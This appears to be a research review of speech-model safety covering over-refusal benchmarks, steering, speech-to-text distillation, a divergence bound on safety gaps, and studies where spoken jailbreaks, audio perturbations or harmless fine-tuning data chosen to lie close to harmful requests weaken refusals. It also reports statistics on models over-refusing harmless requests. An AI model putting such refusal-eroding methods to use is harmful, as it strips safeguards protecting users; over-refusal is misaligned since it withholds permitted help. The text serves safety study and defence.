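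The threshold model used earlier for *SpeechGuard*'s safety-tuned backbone can separate caution from discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. If the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless requests again follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

z(T) − z(O)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. This gives

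Qwen2-Audio: 0.97 − (−0.92) = 1.89

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite: 0.94 − 0.42 = 0.52

Qwen3-Omni: 0.49 − (−0.03) = 0.52

By this measure, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Omni distinguish harmful from harmless requests equally well and differ only in how readily they refuse. Qwen2-Audio distinguishes them better than either. Text models also differ in this ability. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with 0.2% of harmful ones.

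Most of the speech models discriminated poorly. GPT-Audio refused the requests slightly more often with the harmless background than without it, so the background apparently did not help it decide. When Yang, Chun and colleagues added a written description of the background, over-refusal fell on every model they tested. The models could evidently use the context when it was written, which supports the team's view that they make too little use of the audio.

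The high scores also call for caution, because the benchmark records whether a model refused but not whether its answer was useful. If background sound made a model lose track of the spoken request, it might describe the scene instead, which would lower its over-refusal rate without improving its judgement. This could partly explain Qwen2-Audio's lead, and the published rates aren't enough to rule it out.

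Over-refusal and true refusal don't measure robustness, because neither test involves an attack. Qwen2-Audio has the best balance score here, but it lost most of its safe answers in the white-box test by Peng and colleagues. The reshaped models might be just as easy to break. Yang, Qu and colleagues didn't attack them and warn that adversarial audio may still be a risk. The training by Yang, Qu and colleagues concentrates on the first token of the answer, but some jailbroken models in *SpeechGuard* began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content.

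### Changing refusals without retraining

Developers can also change how often a trained model refuses, but most simple methods change refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Yang, Chun and colleagues tried three system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. One emphasised helpfulness, one asked for careful understanding, and one stressed safety and ethics. Over-refusal, the rate at which models refuse harmless requests, was generally highest with the safety prompt and reached 100% in some cases, though MiMo-Audio changed little. Asking for careful understanding had mixed effects.

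The team also tried activation steering on three open models. They computed the average difference between internal states for refused and answered requests, then subtracted it from the model's state while it was responding. This reduced over-refusal, but it also reduced true refusal, and the balance scores fell. In terms of the threshold model, steering seems to have made the models less cautious without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same link when steering text models toward refusal. Several distinct refusal directions all raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in parallel, and differed mainly in how the model phrased its refusals.

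*SARSteer* (2025) proposes a way to weaken this link in audio models. It finds the main directions in which the model's internal states vary across harmless questions, stored as the columns of a matrix U, and removes them from the refusal vector v:

v⊥ = v − UUᵀv

Adding v⊥ to the model's state should then disturb harmless questions less than adding v would. This can only work to the extent that harmful and harmless questions produce different internal states in the model, and that difference is likely to be smallest for harmless questions that closely resemble harmful ones.

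Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason before it answers, had the most promising results in *AOR-Bench*. The prompt told the model to describe the background, identify the request and work out what the speaker probably meant. Over-refusal fell from 43.0% to 18.0% on GPT-Audio, from 31.2% to 5.2% on Gemini-3 and from 43.2% to 20.6% on MiMo-V2-Omni. The starting rates differ from those in the main results, most of all for Gemini-3, so these rates are best compared only within this test.

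The team reports no true-refusal rates for chain-of-thought, so part of the improvement could come from the model refusing less often overall, even when requests are harmful. The prompt also encourages the model to look for an innocent explanation in the background sound. Relying more on that sound could make the model easier to mislead with a deceptive background. Testing this would require harmful requests with such backgrounds, which the benchmark doesn't include.

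## What happens to safety when speech is matched more closely to text

A speech model can also get its refusals from its backbone. If a spoken question puts the backbone in nearly the same internal state as the written question would, the model should refuse the same requests whether they are spoken or written. Much recent progress in spoken question answering comes from training that brings these states closer together. This training can also carry over the backbone's weaknesses, and it doesn't protect the model against altered audio.

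### How training matches speech to text

Most attempts to close the gap between speech and text work through better training, according to *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026). Many use distillation, in which the speech model learns to imitate a teacher model, usually the original text backbone. The teacher receives the transcript of a question and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The speech model receives the same question as audio, and training penalises any difference between its probabilities and the teacher's. Ordinary training, by contrast, only rewards the model for predicting the token that comes next in the data.

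*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* combines the two:

loss = α × (distance from the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − α) × (loss on the next token in the data)

The study trained speech versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with different values of α and measured misalignment, the distance between a model's predictions from speech and its predictions from the equivalent text. Public speech recordings cover few subjects, and ordinary training on them (α = 0) made misalignment on general topics worse as training went on. With distillation, misalignment fell towards an estimated floor of 0.32 for α = 0.25 and 0.13 for α = 1. Pure distillation on synthetic speech from a broad set of web texts lowered the floor to 0.04. Among the models trained on public recordings, misalignment accounted for about 75% of the variation in spoken task scores.

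In *X-OPD* (2026), the speech model writes its own answer first. The teacher has the transcript, and each token in the answer gets the score

log p_teacher(token | transcript, answer so far) − log p_student(token | speech, answer so far)

If the speech model began to comply with a harmful request that the teacher would almost certainly refuse, its opening token would get a strongly negative score. *CORD* (2026) distils from text input to audio input within a single model. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) also compares internal states directly, with a penalty that grows with the angle between the speech and text vectors.

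Some of this matching develops without a dedicated penalty. *Understanding the Modality Gap* trained eight models and found that speech and text vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions in the deeper layers, although the vectors' lengths grew further apart. The models scored about 25 points lower on speech than the language models they were built from scored on text. About 9 of those points came from lost text ability and 16 from the difference between speech and text input, so better matching could recover much of the loss.

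The effect on safety depends on the teacher, because the student learns to imitate the teacher's response to a harmful transcript, whether that is a refusal or a harmful answer. The teacher in *Closing the Gap* was a base model without instruction tuning, so it probably gave the student few refusals to imitate.

### A bound on the difference in safety

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, derive a limit on how far a model's rate of unsafe answers can differ between speech and text. They treat the backbone's internal state as a random draw, with one distribution for written prompts and another for the same prompts read aloud. They measure how far apart the two distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure used earlier for forgetting:

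KL(speech ‖ text) = sum over states of P_speech(state) × log( P_speech(state) / P_text(state) )

The logarithm is natural, and for continuous states the sum becomes an integral. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it grows when speech often produces states that text rarely does. In an invented example with two possible states, written questions lead to state A 50% of the time and to state B 50% of the time, while spoken questions lead to A 60% of the time and to B 40%. The divergence is

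0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.02

If the divergence is at most δ, then

| unsafe rate in speech − unsafe rate in text | ≤ √(δ/2)

The proof assumes that the rest of the backbone processes a given state the same way whether it came from speech or text. Each state then has a single probability of leading to an unsafe answer, and the unsafe rates for speech and text are averages of these probabilities over their respective distributions of states. The averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of states. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(KL/2).

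In the invented example, if state A always leads to an unsafe answer and state B always leads to a refusal, the unsafe rates are 50% in text and 60% in speech. This 10-point difference is almost exactly the largest the bound allows.

| δ | √(δ/2) | What the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | The two rates are within 10 points of each other |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | The two rates are within 50 points of each other |
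| 2 | 1.00 | Nothing, because two rates can never differ by more than 100 points |

Because the bound depends on the square root of the divergence, halving the permitted difference means cutting the divergence to a quarter. To guarantee rates within one percentage point of each other, δ would have to be at most 0.0002.

The bound limits the difference between written and spoken results in both directions, so both weaknesses and refusals transfer from text to speech. With δ = 0.02 again, a written jailbreak that gets unsafe answers 84% of the time must succeed at least 74% of the time when spoken. A model that answers 4% of ordinary written harmful questions unsafely can do so for at most 14% of the spoken ones. The same margin matters more for refusals, because going from 4% to 14% more than triples the number of unsafe answers. Chen, Yu and colleagues call the transfer of weaknesses the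 "alignment curse". They prove the matching result for refusals in an appendix and leave testing it to future work.

### How close the match is in practice

Chen, Yu and colleagues found that written jailbreaks generally still worked on five recent models when a synthetic voice read them aloud, though usually less well than in writing. On two of the models, they also estimated the divergence for three sets of these prompts, using the confidence of a simple classifier trained to tell speech states from text states.

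The table compares these estimates with the models' average harmfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The bound applies to such averages as well as to rates. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Estimated divergence | Largest gap allowed (points) | Measured gap, text minus speech (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.02 | 10 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.22 | 33 | 25 |
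| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 3.33 | 100 | 26 |
| InteractiveOmni | 3.13 | 100 | 61 |
| InteractiveOmni | 3.37 | 100 | 47 |
| InteractiveOmni | 3.40 | 100 | 48 |

The first two gaps are within the bound. The third is hardly larger than the second even though the divergence is far greater, so a poor match allows a difference in safety but doesn't always produce one. InteractiveOmni, which had a poor match on all three sets, gave much less harmful answers to spoken jailbreaks than to written ones. It resembles the weak models in *JALMBench*, which probably resisted some spoken attacks because they couldn't follow them.

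The low estimates may be too low because Chen, Yu and colleagues first compressed the states to 15 dimensions, which can hide differences between two distributions but can't create any. If the true divergence is above 0.02, the guarantee is weaker than 10 points. The high estimates correspond to a classifier that is about 96% confident about which states came from speech. These estimates show that the distributions clearly differ, but they probably don't measure the size of the difference accurately.

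On ordinary harmful questions, the five models had an average harmfulness score of 4 in text and 5 in speech. The share of answers without a standard refusal phrase rose much more, from 10% in text to 26% in speech. Many spoken questions evidently got answers that were neither refusals nor very harmful, perhaps because the models misheard them. A study that counted only refusal phrases would report a 16-point loss of safety.

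### Refusals in text and speech, from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, speech could still undo much of a backbone's safety training. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, put 350 harmful questions to five models in text and in synthetic speech, with nearly the same written instruction in both cases. They also tested the backbones of the four open models. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful, with five answers per question.

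| Model | Original backbone, text | Speech model, text | Speech model, speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.09 | 19.49 | 56.65 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.09 | 10.93 | 28.11 |
| SALMONN-7B | 61.68 | 50.46 | 52.06 |
| SALMONN-13B | 61.77 | 62.57 | 68.76 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | – | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The average for speech across the four open models is 51.4%. The paper's headline figure of 69.14% is higher because a question counts as failed if any of its five answers was harmful.

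Although both Qwen models are compared with the same backbone, the gap between text and speech fell from 37 points in Qwen-Audio to 17 in the newer Qwen2-Audio. Yang, Qu and colleagues plotted the models' final internal states in two dimensions. In Qwen-Audio, harmful and harmless questions mixed together only when they were spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, speech and text shared one cluster, and harmful questions stayed apart from harmless ones, though less clearly in speech. One would expect this if better matching carries refusals over from text to speech. However, Qwen2-Audio may differ in other ways too, and a two-dimensional plot is a rough guide to a space with thousands of dimensions.

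A model can have a small gap between text and speech and still be unsafe. SALMONN-7B gave harmful answers about half the time in both, with rates within two points of each other. Its backbone had no safety training, so there was little refusal behaviour to carry over to speech. Many of its answers were irrelevant, which kept the rates from being higher.

By 2026, the gap had nearly disappeared for openly harmful requests. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented the same requests as text, clean speech, and speech with varied speakers and background sounds. Of the seven model variants it could compare across text and speech, six had English refusal rates in clean speech within 3 points of their rates in text. Qwen3-Omni refused 98.0% of the written requests and 98.2% of the spoken ones. The exception was Gemini-3-Pro, which refused 82.5% in text and 92.1% in speech. Varied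 voices and background sounds made little difference in English. Aloufi and colleagues also found only small differences in toxicity between answers to written and spoken prompts. Phi-4-multimodal's answers were somewhat more toxic when the prompt was spoken, and Qwen2-Audio's when it was written.

Equal refusal rates are consistent with the matching account but don't prove it. Wang and colleagues didn't measure divergences, and developers may have trained these models on spoken refusals directly. InteractiveOmni's harmfulness scores on ordinary questions were also close, at 7 in text and 9 in speech, even though its speech and text states were far apart on the jailbreak prompts.

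Other safeguards carried over less reliably. When asked to repeat or save details such as passwords and account numbers, Gemini-3-Pro disclosed them in 23.9% of written cases and 77.7% of clean spoken ones. Rearranging the bound shows that a gap of g requires a divergence of at least 2g². A gap of 53.8 points therefore needs a divergence of at least

2 × 0.538² = 0.58

How much speech and text diverge depends on the prompts, so a close match on openly harmful requests would give no assurance about requests like these. The open models didn't show this pattern. Qwen3-Omni disclosed the details around 70% of the time in both speech and text, though slightly less often in speech.

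### Risks that are only audible

Matching speech to its transcript can't teach a model to respond to cues that the transcript leaves out. The second part of *VoxSafeBench* tests requests whose words are harmless but whose voice or background makes them risky. A child might ask how to use a power drill, for example, or someone with slurred speech might ask for driving directions. An answer counts as safe only if it mentions the cue and then warns the speaker, declines or suggests something safer.

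GPT-4o-Audio answered all of the children's requests directly. Qwen3-Omni responded safely to 0.5% of them, although it recognised a child's voice 90.0% of the time when asked whether the speaker was a child or an adult. The table gives the corresponding percentages for Gemini-3-Pro and for Qwen3-Omni in its reasoning mode. The last column shows the results when the same model received the cue in writing.

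| Cue | Model | Recognised when asked | Safe response, cue in audio | Safe response, cue in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | Gemini-3-Pro | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| Child's voice | Qwen3-Omni | 92.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 |
| Slurred speech | Gemini-3-Pro | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| Slurred speech | Qwen3-Omni | 81.6 | 25.9 | 62.5 |
| Child in the background | Gemini-3-Pro | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 |
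| Child in the background | Qwen3-Omni | 96.0 | 49.3 | 68.0 |
| Angry voice | Gemini-3-Pro | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |
| Angry voice | Qwen3-Omni | 48.0 | 1.3 | 22.0 |

For most of these cues, the models can often recognize the risk in speech and respond well to a written description of it, but they fail to respond as well when the risk is in speech. With anger, however, both models usually responded poorly even when the cue was in writing.

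Distillation from a bare transcript could contribute to this failure. The teacher reads the same words whether a child or an adult spoke them, so the student has the same target for both. The bound makes the conflict precise. If the states for each voice are within δ of those for the transcript, the rates of safe responses to the two voices can each differ from the transcript's rate by √(δ/2), and from each other by at most

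2 × √(δ/2)

At δ = 0.02, this is 20 points. A model that warned 90% of children and no adults would need a divergence of at least 0.4 for at least one of the voices. A model that matched the transcript perfectly would respond to both voices in the same way, so it could not warn children without also warning adults.

The models in *VoxSafeBench* can still tell a child from an adult, so they evidently don't match speech to text closely enough to lose that information. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training treats speech mainly as a way to recover the words, which would do little to teach a model to act on other information in the voice. One possible remedy is to give the teacher more than the transcript. In *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?*, the student learns from the backbone's answer to a text description of the speech. If that description mentioned the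 child, the student could have a more suitable answer to imitate, provided the teacher could respond appropriately to that detail.

The scores for audible risks are lenient because every model received a reminder that the voice and background might matter, but they are also strict because a cautious answer earns no credit unless it mentions the cue. Most of the speech was synthetic, but replacing it with human recordings for some of the cues changed the average scores by at most 3.2 points.

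### Altered audio lies outside the bound

A perturbation also adds something to the audio that the transcript doesn't contain, but an attacker chooses it to change the answer. The bound applies to ordinary speech and its transcript. Altered recordings have their own distribution of internal states, and a close match between ordinary speech and text doesn't limit how far that distribution can be from either. A model could have δ = 0 on ordinary speech and still give a harmful answer to every altered recording. Chen, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the signal may break the match between speech and text.

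The rearranged bound gives an idea of how far an attack has to move the states. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 4% of written harmful questions and to 97% of the same questions in altered audio. The divergence between the altered speech and the text must then be at least

2 × 0.93² = 1.73

Matching speech closely to text on ordinary recordings does not help prevent such a shift, for the same reason that refusals learned on clean speech fail on altered audio.

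Even sound without words can shift a model's internal states far from their original position, as Yang, Qu and colleagues found when they added silence or random noise to written harmful questions without changing the text. For Qwen-Audio, this changed the share of questions with at least one harmful answer out of five by up to 32.58 percentage points. Qwen2-Audio's closer match between speech and text also did not protect it in the white-box test by Peng and colleagues.

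## How further training on harmless speech weakens refusal

A speech model's refusals can also weaken without an attacker. People often fine-tune a finished model on their own recordings to adapt it to a subject or a group of speakers, and this can make it refuse fewer harmful requests even if every recording is harmless.

The effect first became known from text models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat separately on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to grade the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect.

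Qi and colleagues offered two explanations. The models might have forgotten their safety training, or helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict, so that training for one weakens the other. Only the second would mean that safety was lost because the models became more helpful. General forgetting doesn't fit the later evidence very well, because safety seems unusually fragile. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on only 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate on a safety-trained Llama 3 model from 0% to 85.7%, while two other recently learned skills declined much less.

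### Fine-tuning on randomly chosen speech

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, a preprint from April 2026, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr fine-tuned three speech models, Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. They froze the audio encoders and trained LoRA matrices on the backbones. Their main training set was SD-QA, which has 6,083 recordings of factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed.

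For the safety tests, a synthetic voice read 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 939 from SafetyBench, and a classifier labelled the answers. The recordings were unaltered, so the results measure safety without an attack, although the paper calls them jailbreak success rates. The table shows the percentage of requests in each test that received harmful answers, before and after training on random samples of SD-QA.

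| Model | Test | Before | Random 25% | Random 50% | Random 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | AdvBench | 4.62 | 5.38 | 2.88 | 32.69 |
| Kimi-Audio | SafetyBench | 14.16 | 12.78 | 12.46 | 25.45 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | AdvBench | 7.69 | 13.85 | 18.27 | 24.62 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | SafetyBench | 11.71 | 19.60 | 21.83 | 24.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AdvBench | 0.19 | 5.19 | 12.31 | 10.96 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | SafetyBench | 3.41 | 19.28 | 22.36 | 21.94 |

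After fine-tuning on random samples, the closest case to ordinary practice, harmful answers became more common in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Qwen2.5-Omni answered one AdvBench request harmfully before fine-tuning and 27 to 64 afterward.

Kimi-Audio's results are harder to interpret. It gave 24 harmful answers on AdvBench before training, then 28, 15 and 170 as the training sample grew. The first two changes could be due to chance. The jump from 15 to 170 is far too large for that, but it is hard to see why 50% more data would produce eleven times as many harmful answers. The paper gives only one result per condition, so another sample or training run might produce quite a different number.

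### Harmless questions that lie close to harmful ones

Some harmless examples weaken refusal much more than others. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) looked for harmless text examples that would push a model's weights in much the same direction as harmful ones. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 of them gave an attack success rate of over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

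Roh and colleagues selected recordings by distance instead. An encoder turns each harmless recording i and each harmful recording j into vectors eᵢ and hⱼ, scaled to length 1. The distance between them is

d(i, j) = 1 − eᵢ · hⱼ

which is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. A harmless recording's score is its distance to the nearest harmful one:

d_min(i) = smallest d(i, j) over all j

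The team trained on the recordings with the lowest scores. What counts as close depends on the encoder, and they compared four:

- **Own encoder:** the audio encoder of the model being fine-tuned.
- **Words:** a text encoder applied to transcripts, which ignores the voice. The models still trained on the audio.
- **Sound:** WavLM, which is sensitive to the speaker, intonation and recording conditions.
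- **Words and sound:** Whisper-Large-V3, a speech recogniser whose vectors reflect both.

The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench after training on a quarter of SD-QA. Qwen2.5-Omni's own encoder is Whisper-Large-V3, so two of its columns are the same.

| Model | Before | Random | Closest: own encoder | Closest: words | Closest: sound | Closest: words and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
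| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 58.08 | 87.12 | 34.62 | 33.08 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 14.81 | 20.19 | 2.88 | 21.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 30.09 | 9.42 | 23.46 | 30.09 |

In the worst case, Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 453 of the 520 requests, up from 24. A content filter would probably not catch the training questions responsible. The questions closest in wording to a harmful request sometimes share its topic, such as a factual question about which organisation carried out the 9/11 attacks. Closeness in an audio encoder is usually impossible to notice. The polio question was among the closest, at a distance of 0.015 from a request about hacking, and a question about the language of Monaco was among the farthest, at 0.038.

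The 87% figure is specific to one test. On SafetyBench, the same model's rate rose only from 14.16% to 26.30%. The distances in the paper's examples are to AdvBench requests. If the team also used these requests to select training questions, it chose questions close to the test questions, which could explain part of the difference.

A random quarter is also not an ideal comparison. SD-QA's 6,083 recordings cover 11 accents, and 6,083 is 11 times 553, so the dataset probably contains 553 questions read once in each accent. Selecting by words would then tend to take all the versions of a question together, so a quarter of the data would contain about 140 different questions, compared with about 530 in a random quarter. The repetition alone might change a model more. The quarter farthest from harmful requests in words should be just as repetitive, but it left Kimi-Audio with 17 harmful answers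 instead of 453, which is better evidence that closeness matters.

The sound of the training questions also matters, not just their words. When the team added café noise to the same closely matched questions, Kimi-Audio's rate on AdvBench was 0.96%, compared with 87.12% without the noise. With traffic noise, it was 18.46%. This test, which the team calls exploratory, suggests that the worst case depends on fairly particular recordings.

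### Why the damaging kind of closeness differs

Kimi-Audio was most affected by closeness in words, while Qwen2.5-Omni was more sensitive to closeness in sound. Roh and colleagues attribute this difference to the path from encoder to backbone. Kimi-Audio has two encoders, one of which produces discrete tokens that keep the content of speech but lose much of the speaker's voice. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses its encoder's output through a small network, which may discard the features that WavLM detects. Qwen2.5-Omni sends its encoder's output to the backbone unmodified, so details of the voice can still affect the backbone.

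This is plausible, but the results fit it only loosely. Qwen2.5-Omni did worse with the Whisper selection, which combines words and sound, than with WavLM. Audio Flamingo 3's highest rate, 32.12%, came after training on the three quarters of the data closest in words, though the paper identifies the combination of words and sound as its main weakness. The models were also trained differently, with Kimi-Audio using ten times Audio Flamingo 3's learning rate and five passes through the data instead of three. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates generally did more damage to safety, so these settings could explain part of Kimi-Audio's larger losses, though not why words mattered most.

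Distance alone does not easily explain the results for Audio Flamingo 3. Training on the quarter of recordings closest in sound led to a rate of 2.88%, and training on the farthest three quarters led to 1.35%, both below the original 7.69%. These two subsets make up the entire training pool, yet random samples from that pool gave rates of 13.85% to 24.62%. If the number of close recordings determined the damage, a random quarter should have been no worse than the closest quarter. Either something else about the selected recordings matters a good deal, or the results vary greatly between training runs.

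The choice of dataset also matters. Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to 30.09% of the AdvBench requests after training on the closest quarter of SD-QA, but to only 1.15% after training on the closest quarter of MMSU, a set of spoken multiple-choice questions. Kimi-Audio's rate after training on the closest quarter of MMSU was 65.58%. Closeness was measured with each model's own encoder.

### The same questions as speech and as text

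To see whether speech itself was responsible, Roh and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on written transcripts of the same questions. They left out Kimi-Audio because its public training code requires audio. These are the AdvBench results, in percent, for the quarter of SD-QA closest in words.

| Model | Before | Trained on speech | Trained on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 20.19 | 2.12 |
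| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 9.42 | 16.35 |

Speech training made Audio Flamingo 3 less safe and text training made it safer. Both made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe, and text did more damage.

The team argues that Audio Flamingo 3 places speech far from text inside the backbone, in a region that safety training on text hardly covered. Training on speech therefore erodes refusals, while training on text leaves them intact because text passes through the region where the model learned to refuse. But the team also uses text's path through that region to explain why text did more damage in Qwen2.5-Omni. Qi and colleagues had also found that written training data weakens refusals. Perhaps the separation in Audio Flamingo 3 mostly stops text training from affecting spoken requests. That would explain an unchanged rate, but not a fall from 40 harmful answers to 11.

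### Losing refusal while still recognising harm

Roh and colleagues looked inside two of the models using the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), removing such a direction from a text model's activations led it to answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For the speech models, the team used the original model's internal state h at the last input position of each AdvBench request and calculated, for every layer of the backbone,

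r = (average h over refused requests) − (average h over answered requests)

They scaled r to length 1, which gives r̂, and measured how far each state lies along it:

p = h · r̂

A higher p means the state lies further towards refusal. The direction stays fixed, so a change in p shows how fine-tuning has moved the model's states.

In both original models, p rose sharply between layers 20 and 26 of the 28 (numbered from 0). Fine-tuning on speech removed most of this rise. For Audio Flamingo 3, average p at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34 after training on the quarter of the data closest in wording, and to 8 after training on the closest three quarters. The share of harmful answers rose to 20.19% and 32.12%, respectively. Qwen2.5-Omni's average fell from about 310 to 37.

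The strength of this signal doesn't directly measure safety. After training on speech, Qwen2.5-Omni lost 88% of its signal, yet only 9.42% of its answers were harmful. After training on transcripts, its signal was slightly stronger, at about 42, but it gave more harmful answers. The paper says text training suppressed the signal more than speech training did, but these two figures show the opposite.

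The direction is also unreliable for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the original model had answered only one of the 520 requests. The "answered" average is therefore a single state, and r includes whatever was peculiar to that request, such as its topic or wording. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so this one has about six times as much random error as Audio Flamingo 3's average over 40 requests. For Audio Flamingo 3, the "refused" average may be the problem. The team counted the remaining 480 requests as refused, but Foo and Lee found that the same model refused only 68% of harmful requests in their own test, so some of the 480 answers may have been harmless without being refusals.

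Foo and Lee's removal tests, reported in September 2026, are better evidence about where refusal depends on such a direction, because they fitted it on hundreds of pairs of requests. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction affected the first token of the answer most at layer 17, and still about half as much at layer 26. Restoring each request's original position along the direction at layer 16 recovered 95% of the lost lean towards refusal. These layers overlap with the ones that changed in the fine-tuned models. However, Foo and Lee tested the original models, so they can't confirm that changes in these layers caused the extra harmful answers after fine-tuning. A single direction may also miss part of the change, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports several distinct ones.

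Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them, though they didn't test recognition directly. A frozen encoder produces the same vectors before and after fine-tuning, but the backbone changes, and much of the judgement about harm presumably happens there. Even finding information about harm in the backbone wouldn't prove that the model uses it. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly along their direction, but removing that direction there had very little effect on refusal. The best evidence that the models still recognise harm is indirect. A general written instruction to refuse harmful requests restores most refusals, which would be hard to explain if the model could no longer tell which requests were harmful.

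The paper says this split between recognition and refusal doesn't occur in text models, where fine-tuning overwrites both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence against that in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They identified separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in text models, then asked the models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Moving the internal state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while moving it along the refusal direction generally didn't.

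Zhao and colleagues next fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The model began to comply with new harmful requests, but its states moved very little along the harmfulness direction. The training data was openly harmful, so the experiment isn't an exact parallel to fine-tuning on harmless speech. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reaches a similar conclusion about text models fine-tuned on harmless data, and locates the fault in the step that turns recognition of harm into refusal. Recognizing harmful requests but failing to refuse them doesn't seem to be specific to speech models.

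It is less clear why harmless training should affect refusal. Roh and colleagues suggest that speech models inherit refusal from text and have had little training in refusing spoken requests, so training them to answer harmless recordings similar to harmful ones can teach them to answer the harmful ones too. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a more general theory. It proposes that the first training steps may leave the weights that matter for safety unchanged, but the curvature of the training loss then steers later steps towards changing them. Under the theory's conditions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time makes it 16 times as large. That growth can't continue indefinitely, and Qi and colleagues found that more passes through the data didn't always make a model more harmful.

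### Choosing safer data, or adding a safety prompt

If the closest recordings do the most damage, developers could train on the farthest ones instead. Roh and colleagues tried this, measuring distance by words and by sound. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench for different shares of SD-QA.

| Model | Before | Words, farthest 25% | Words, 50% | Words, 75% | Sound, farthest 25% | Sound, 50% | Sound, 75% |
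|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 3.27 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 2.12 | 21.54 | 8.18 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.31 | 5.96 | 1.73 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 9.62 | 1.73 | 10.77 | 6.54 | 1.73 |

Audio Flamingo 3 became safer than the original model in every case, including on SafetyBench. *DataShield* (2026) similarly reports that text models became safer when fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples it ranked as least risky. For Kimi-Audio, selecting by words worked on AdvBench, but with half of the data its SafetyBench rate rose from 14.16% to 23.32%.

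Filtering didn't protect Qwen2.5-Omni. Its AdvBench rate rose with every selection, and its SafetyBench rate went from 3.41% to as high as 21.30%. The one improvement the paper lists, a SafetyBench rate of 1.73% after training on the farthest three quarters in sound, is probably a copying error. It is identical to the AdvBench result beside it and doesn't correspond to a whole number of SafetyBench's 939 requests. The team suggests that any further training may easily disturb a model that gave almost no harmful answers to begin with.

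Training data with step-by-step reasoning weakened refusal less. After fine-tuning on MELD, a set with such reasoning, Audio Flamingo 3's AdvBench rate stayed between 7.69% and 8.27%, and its SafetyBench rate fell from 11.71% to about 7%. Qwen2.5-Omni's AdvBench rate rose to at most 1.15%. The team thinks reasoning gives a model a chance to notice a harmful request and change course, and it shows an answer in which this happens. But both models' AdvBench rates were about as low after training on MMSU, whose answers are single letters, so reasoning may not be the cause. SafetyBench provides better evidence that reasoning helps, since Audio Flamingo 3's rate there fell after MELD but rose slightly after MMSU.

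A system prompt was more reliable. The team told three of the fine-tuned models to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests and tested them again.

| Model | AdvBench, no prompt (%) | AdvBench, with prompt (%) | SafetyBench, no prompt (%) | SafetyBench, with prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 65.58 | 0.00 | 17.78 | 0.43 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.42 | 0.00 | 21.41 | 5.86 |
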